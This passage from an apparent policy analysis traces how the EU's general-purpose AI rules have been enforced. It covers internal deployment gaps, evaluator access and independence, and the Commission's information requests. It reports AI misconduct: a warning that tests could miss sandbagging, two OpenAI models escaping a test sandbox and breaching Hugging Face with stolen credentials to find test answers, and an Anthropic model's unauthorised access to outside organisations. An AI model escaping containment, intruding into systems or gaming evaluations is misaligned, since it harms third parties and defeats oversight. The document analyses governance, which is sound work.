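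The Code's text partly supports Murray's worry. A model that was on the market before the Code was published can serve as the reference without having gone through the full assessment, as long as there is no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider also runs the benchmarks itself, and these may be "light-weight". But a new flagship model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors cannot qualify, and flagship models are the most likely to bring new dangers. Campos's argument is stronger, provided that the AI Office reads the justifications companies must give in their Model Reports.

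### Models used only inside a company

Papadatos believed the Act covers only models on the EU market, so a company could use a model purely for its own AI research without the Code applying. He called this a crucial gap because such models are a significant source of loss-of-control risk. They may also be more capable than any publicly available model. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and the evaluator METR estimated in 2026 that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones.

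*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats whether the Act covers internal deployment as an open legal question. The case for exclusion starts from Article 2, which distinguishes AI systems from the models inside them. The Act applies to a system once its provider puts it into service, which includes the provider's own use in the EU. It applies to a general-purpose model only once the provider places it on the market. The Act's definition of such models also leaves out those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. *Recital 97*, in the Act's preamble, exempts "purely internal processes" if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

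The case for inclusion relies on the same recital, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Companies seldom use a bare model internally. They connect it to code, tools and computing power, which together form a system. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to cover any business use. The recital also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines count a model as placed on the market if it is used in internal processes essential to a product or service for third parties. A model that helps to build the company's next commercial model arguably meets that test.

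The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) that this exception is narrow, because the Act separates scientific research from research aimed at products. Apollo draws this distinction partly from EU chemicals law and accepts that the Commission may read the exception more broadly.

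Papadatos was too categorical, but he may be right about the case that worried him most. Much of the argument for inclusion depends on a recital, which can help interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. The argument also requires a link to the EU, so the Commission would struggle to show that the Act applies if a Californian company kept both the model and its output away from European staff and customers. The gap is smaller for models the company later releases in the EU, because signatories must assess these during development and describe in their Model Reports how they have used them, including to develop other models.

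### Company practice since 2025

Outsiders cannot check directly whether companies met 75% of the commitments by mid-2026. Signatories send their full Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office, but the public sees summaries at most, which CSET criticised when the Code came out. Implementation also started slowly. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the signatories' task force with the AI Office first met at the end of January 2026. OpenAI's account of how its work aligned with the Code came only two days before enforcement began, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

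The best public evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies for it, using evidence up to 3 June. Robert Trager, who leads GovAI's work on international governance, was on the panel, but each expert's grades are confidential.

Coverage of risks has improved, as Papadatos and Campos expected. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use, and Meta has added provisions on loss of control and more detail on how harm could arise. But the reviewers found that the new frameworks had "weak teeth" and that some lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

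Campos's prediction about stopping has fared worse. He thought the Code would rule out policies that let a company continue with makeshift safeguards, because a signatory may proceed only if it has judged the risks acceptable. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, in some cases because competitors might not pause. The Code covers the first three and makes no exception for competition.

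These public pledges may not be the documents that count for the Code. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* separates the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers legal requirements. A company could therefore relax its voluntary policy and still promise the AI Office that it will stop. If one has, the AI Office now holds a firmer commitment than the public can see, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

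Campos's doubts about the worst companies look sound so far. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores out of 4 of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and F grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. xAI and Mistral both signed the Code. The reviewers urged Mistral to publish a full safety framework, although it may have sent one to the AI Office. Meta, which refused to sign, rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The index covers more than the Code does, but on this evidence, whether a company signed is a poor guide to whether it is improving.

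The Code is also not the only reason the frameworks became fuller. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Anthropic released its compliance framework in December 2025 to meet that law. Meta must comply with it too, which may explain why Meta now covers more of the same risks even though it rejected the Code.

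## How the groups have worked on enforcement

### The Commission's powers

Four articles of the AI Act set out what the Commission can do to a provider of a general-purpose model. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information. Article 92 lets it test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it, when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets it ask the provider to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets it fine the provider.

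The Commission normally begins with a request for information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company for not responding, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Tests and corrective action are stronger measures, and a fine for breaking the rules themselves is the last resort.

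The Act left much of the procedure open, including how deeply testers could look into a model and who would count as independent. On 12 March 2026 the Commission published a draft implementing regulation, a binding act that fills in such details, and took comments until 9 April. The draft created no new duties for providers, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) noted, but it would determine how much the Commission could learn about them.

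### The Future of Life Institute's reply

The Institute responded in April with *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), which supported the Commission's approach and made seven recommendations.

Uuk particularly welcomed the powers of access. The Act mentions access through an API, which lets outside software send queries to a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The draft added the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the provider's own employees have. Uuk argued that some risks do not show up when testers can only send queries. When the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, it warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model could have underperformed on purpose without METR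 noticing.

Uuk also supported a power to make providers switch off any logging of the Commission's tests. A provider with logs of the tests might adapt its model to pass them.

The technology industry association CCIA Europe (2026) opposed both provisions. It called the access "unlimited" and wanted the Commission to use APIs first and deeper access only as a last resort. It also argued that logs are part of the cybersecurity that Article 55 requires, and proposed controlled test environments and confidentiality commitments instead. This objection has some force, because a tester who can reach the weights without leaving a record could also copy them. But a test is of little use if the company can read the questions. A log of who connected and how much data they transferred out would help to catch someone stealing the weights without revealing the questions, so the two sides may have been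 closer than they sounded.

They disagreed more on interim measures. The draft let the Commission act urgently before opening a case, for instance by keeping a model off the market, if there was a risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. Uuk called this indispensable. CCIA Europe replied that EU law grants such powers only over AI systems, not over models, and that an implementing regulation cannot extend the law it implements. A provider that receives such an order could well make the same argument in court.

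### Who may evaluate a model

Uuk's longest recommendation concerned the independence of outside evaluators. Under the draft, the Commission would consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with providers in the previous 12 months. Uuk found this weak by EU standards. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires its experts to declare their interests from the past five years. The draft also left out research funding, seats on advisory boards and access to a provider's computing power.

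He proposed that evaluators should have no current ties to any provider, publish their interests from the past three years, and stay away from jobs with providers for 12 months afterwards. For past ties, he suggested two phases:

- Until 2 August 2028, past ties would not restrict anyone, so an engineer could leave an AI company and start evaluating models at once.
- After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. For the two years before that, the Commission would consider only ties to the company whose model it was testing, and these would not automatically disqualify anyone.

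The Institute proposed the transition, which was never in the Commission's draft. It is surprisingly lenient for an organisation that had told legislators not to let companies police themselves. Uuk's reason was that few people can do this work, and many of them are in industry. The ban on returning to a provider would have done more to protect the tests, since an evaluator who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to go easy on it.

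### What the Commission adopted

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is dated 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began. The regulation kept all the provisions that Uuk had supported but left out most of the additions he had requested.

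| The Institute's recommendation | In the adopted text? |
|---|---|
| Stricter rules on evaluators' independence and competence | In part |
| Interim measures at any stage, and explicitly for models already on the market | No |
| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a provider | No explicit rule |
| Grounds and limits for periodic penalty payments | No |
| Published summaries of findings, and a way for civil society to submit evidence | No |
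| Test periods that match a model's complexity and risk | No |
| Access to models both with and without their safeguards | Not explicitly |

Experts must now declare their interests, as Uuk had asked. The Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt, but Uuk wanted dismissal to be mandatory. The Commission must consider contracts from "at least" the previous 12 months, but these do not automatically exclude anyone. The text includes neither the 2028 transition nor the ban on later employment.

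The last recommendation may have succeeded in substance. Providers must ensure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and the Commission can still ask for the access that employees have. A safeguard that blocks answers about pathogens makes it hard for testers to find out what information the model has about them, so the Commission has a good argument for requesting a version without that safeguard.

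Industry won some changes too. Companies now have at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, though CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks. They can also submit reasoned objections to an evaluator. The Commission dropped a phrase that let it reopen closed cases "at any time" and gave examples of when it might reopen them.

The refusals matter most to people outside the Commission and the large AI companies. A small firm that builds its product on another company's model can complain to the AI Office, but it has no explicit promise that its identity will be kept from the supplier, which could raise prices or cut off access. The regulation also does not require the Commission to publish its test results.

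### A contract to help test the models

SaferAI and GovAI have a more direct part in enforcement. On 2 February 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, announced that the AI Office had chosen its consortium to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SaferAI and SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, as partners. GovAI is a subcontractor for threat modelling, alongside Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. The contract was SecureBio's second major government contract for biological tests, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026).

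The contract is one of six lots in a tender worth €9.08 million, a figure that the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* also gave. The lot on these weapons was worth €1.8 million, according to *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025). That is €600,000 a year for six organisations, if they bid the full amount. The other lots cover cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, wider social risks and software for testing AI agents.

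Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. They build new tests that stay private to the Commission, which makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass them. They also fit existing public tests into the same scheme, write a standard procedure for risk assessments, and brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents. On request, they do more complex studies, such as of how much a model helps someone do harm.

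SaferAI's staff had criticised the Code for letting companies decide how much risk is acceptable. SaferAI can now help the Commission develop its own thresholds for when one group of risks becomes dangerous. These thresholds will inform the Commission's tests and do not bind companies, but a provider whose own limits are much looser may have to explain why.

### Advising, judging and being paid

SaferAI has commented on drafts of the Code, publicly graded the companies it covers, and taken paid work on testing their models. A GovAI colleague helped draft the Code, and GovAI is now a subcontractor. The Future of Life Institute is not in this consortium, but it also grades companies and lobbies on how the Commission should evaluate them.

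There is a good case for hiring such groups. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for public contracts, wrote that EU tenders on AI routinely went to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork but not the subject. He had some interest in attracting bidders, although he offered to help them for free. The British government has also treated SaferAI's skills as rare. Its procurement site, Find a Tender, lists an October 2025 contract for which SaferAI was the only bidder, with an "absence of competition for technical reasons". This is modest evidence, because a buyer that wants a particular supplier has a reason to describe it as the only one. Still, many of the other people with the right skills work for the AI companies and would have a worse conflict of interest.

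One concern is that SaferAI may be less free to criticise the Code now that it has the Commission, which would have to answer such criticism, as a client. It has been one of the Code's better-informed critics. SaferAI could also get more work from the Commission if the tests reveal more danger. And a company facing a fine might object that one of the organisations behind the evidence had already publicly given it a poor grade.

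The new regulation addresses only some of this. Evaluators must keep what they learn confidential, so SaferAI could not use private test results in its ratings. The independence requirements cover ties to AI providers but do not mention ties to campaign groups or involvement in writing the rules. They apply to experts the Commission appoints to evaluate models on its behalf, so a contractor that only designs tests may fall outside them. CCIA Europe wanted evaluators to be independent of the Commission as well, and chosen by open procurement. The consortium won its work through a public tender.

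The overlap seems acceptable as long as Commission officials decide what the results mean and whether to act on them. SaferAI could make it easier to defend by disclosing the contract whenever it grades a company or comments on enforcement, as Papadatos did with his feedback on the Code.

A similar overlap exists on the Scientific Panel, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on extreme risks, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Moës has served as executive director of The Future Society, which campaigns for strict enforcement. The Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. CCIA Europe had a point when it objected to this, since an expert who has raised an alert about a model should not also check whether the alert was justified. The Commission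 kept the power, but it can avoid the problem by appointing a different panel member.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the Office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The open letter of June 2025 had asked for 100 people in the Office's safety unit. The Office faced its first hard case before those powers began.

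In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment. They reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. They were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

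This looks like the kind of event that rules on systemic risk are for, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers it, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) explains that the main obstacle is the Act's exception for models still in research, development or prototyping. One of the two models seems to fit that exception closely, since OpenAI called it "an internal-only research prototype" that the company had never intended to release.

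The Commission has a better case over the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just been released, because the duties for a model on the market also cover risks from its development. But the Commission would have to show that Sol was available in the EU at the relevant time, and perhaps that the version in the test was legally the same model. It would also need to work out what each model contributed to the attack. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined to tell the German news site heise which model versions were available in the EU. Papadatos had warned a year earlier that purely internal models might escape the rules, and the more capable of the two models may be the first serious example.

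Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Euractiv reported that OpenAI did notify the EU under the Act, so his complaint may have been about timing.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Huxiu. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents providers and Euractiv reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

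Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them. The Commission asked how the developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

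Mätzler notes that the Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel restores a little of what whistleblowers lost in the Code's final text.

The Commission's public language became tougher in the autumn. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The topics Virkkunen listed are close to those of August,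 so some of the requests may have been the same.

In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to Uuk's newsletter, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have announced any model evaluation, formal case or fine under these rules.

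### The November letter

So far, the Commission has relied mainly on what companies tell it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that even full access would not entirely solve this, because companies also choose how to measure safety. For example, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes. This is a cautious choice, since it risks overstating the model's abilities, but another company could count refusals as failures. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of such decisions and have providers explain how they made each one.

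The AI safety organisations The Future Society, CeSIA (a French centre) and Pour Demain wrote an open letter about the problem to the European Council, which brings together the heads of the member states' governments. Two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. The signatories named in Uuk's summary do not include the Future of Life Institute, GovAI or SaferAI.

The letter argues that systemic risk changed drastically in 2026, as models acquired dangerous hacking abilities and attacked European computer systems. It asks for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, with the information requests followed by evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. It also asks the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, for example about their computing use and test results. This second request is probably more urgent, because the strictest duties apply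 only to models above a computing threshold, and providers report that figure themselves.

Neither the European Council nor the Commission appears to have replied publicly. The November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are in line with the first request, but are still at the information-gathering stage. On verification, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which would go further than anything in the implementing regulation.
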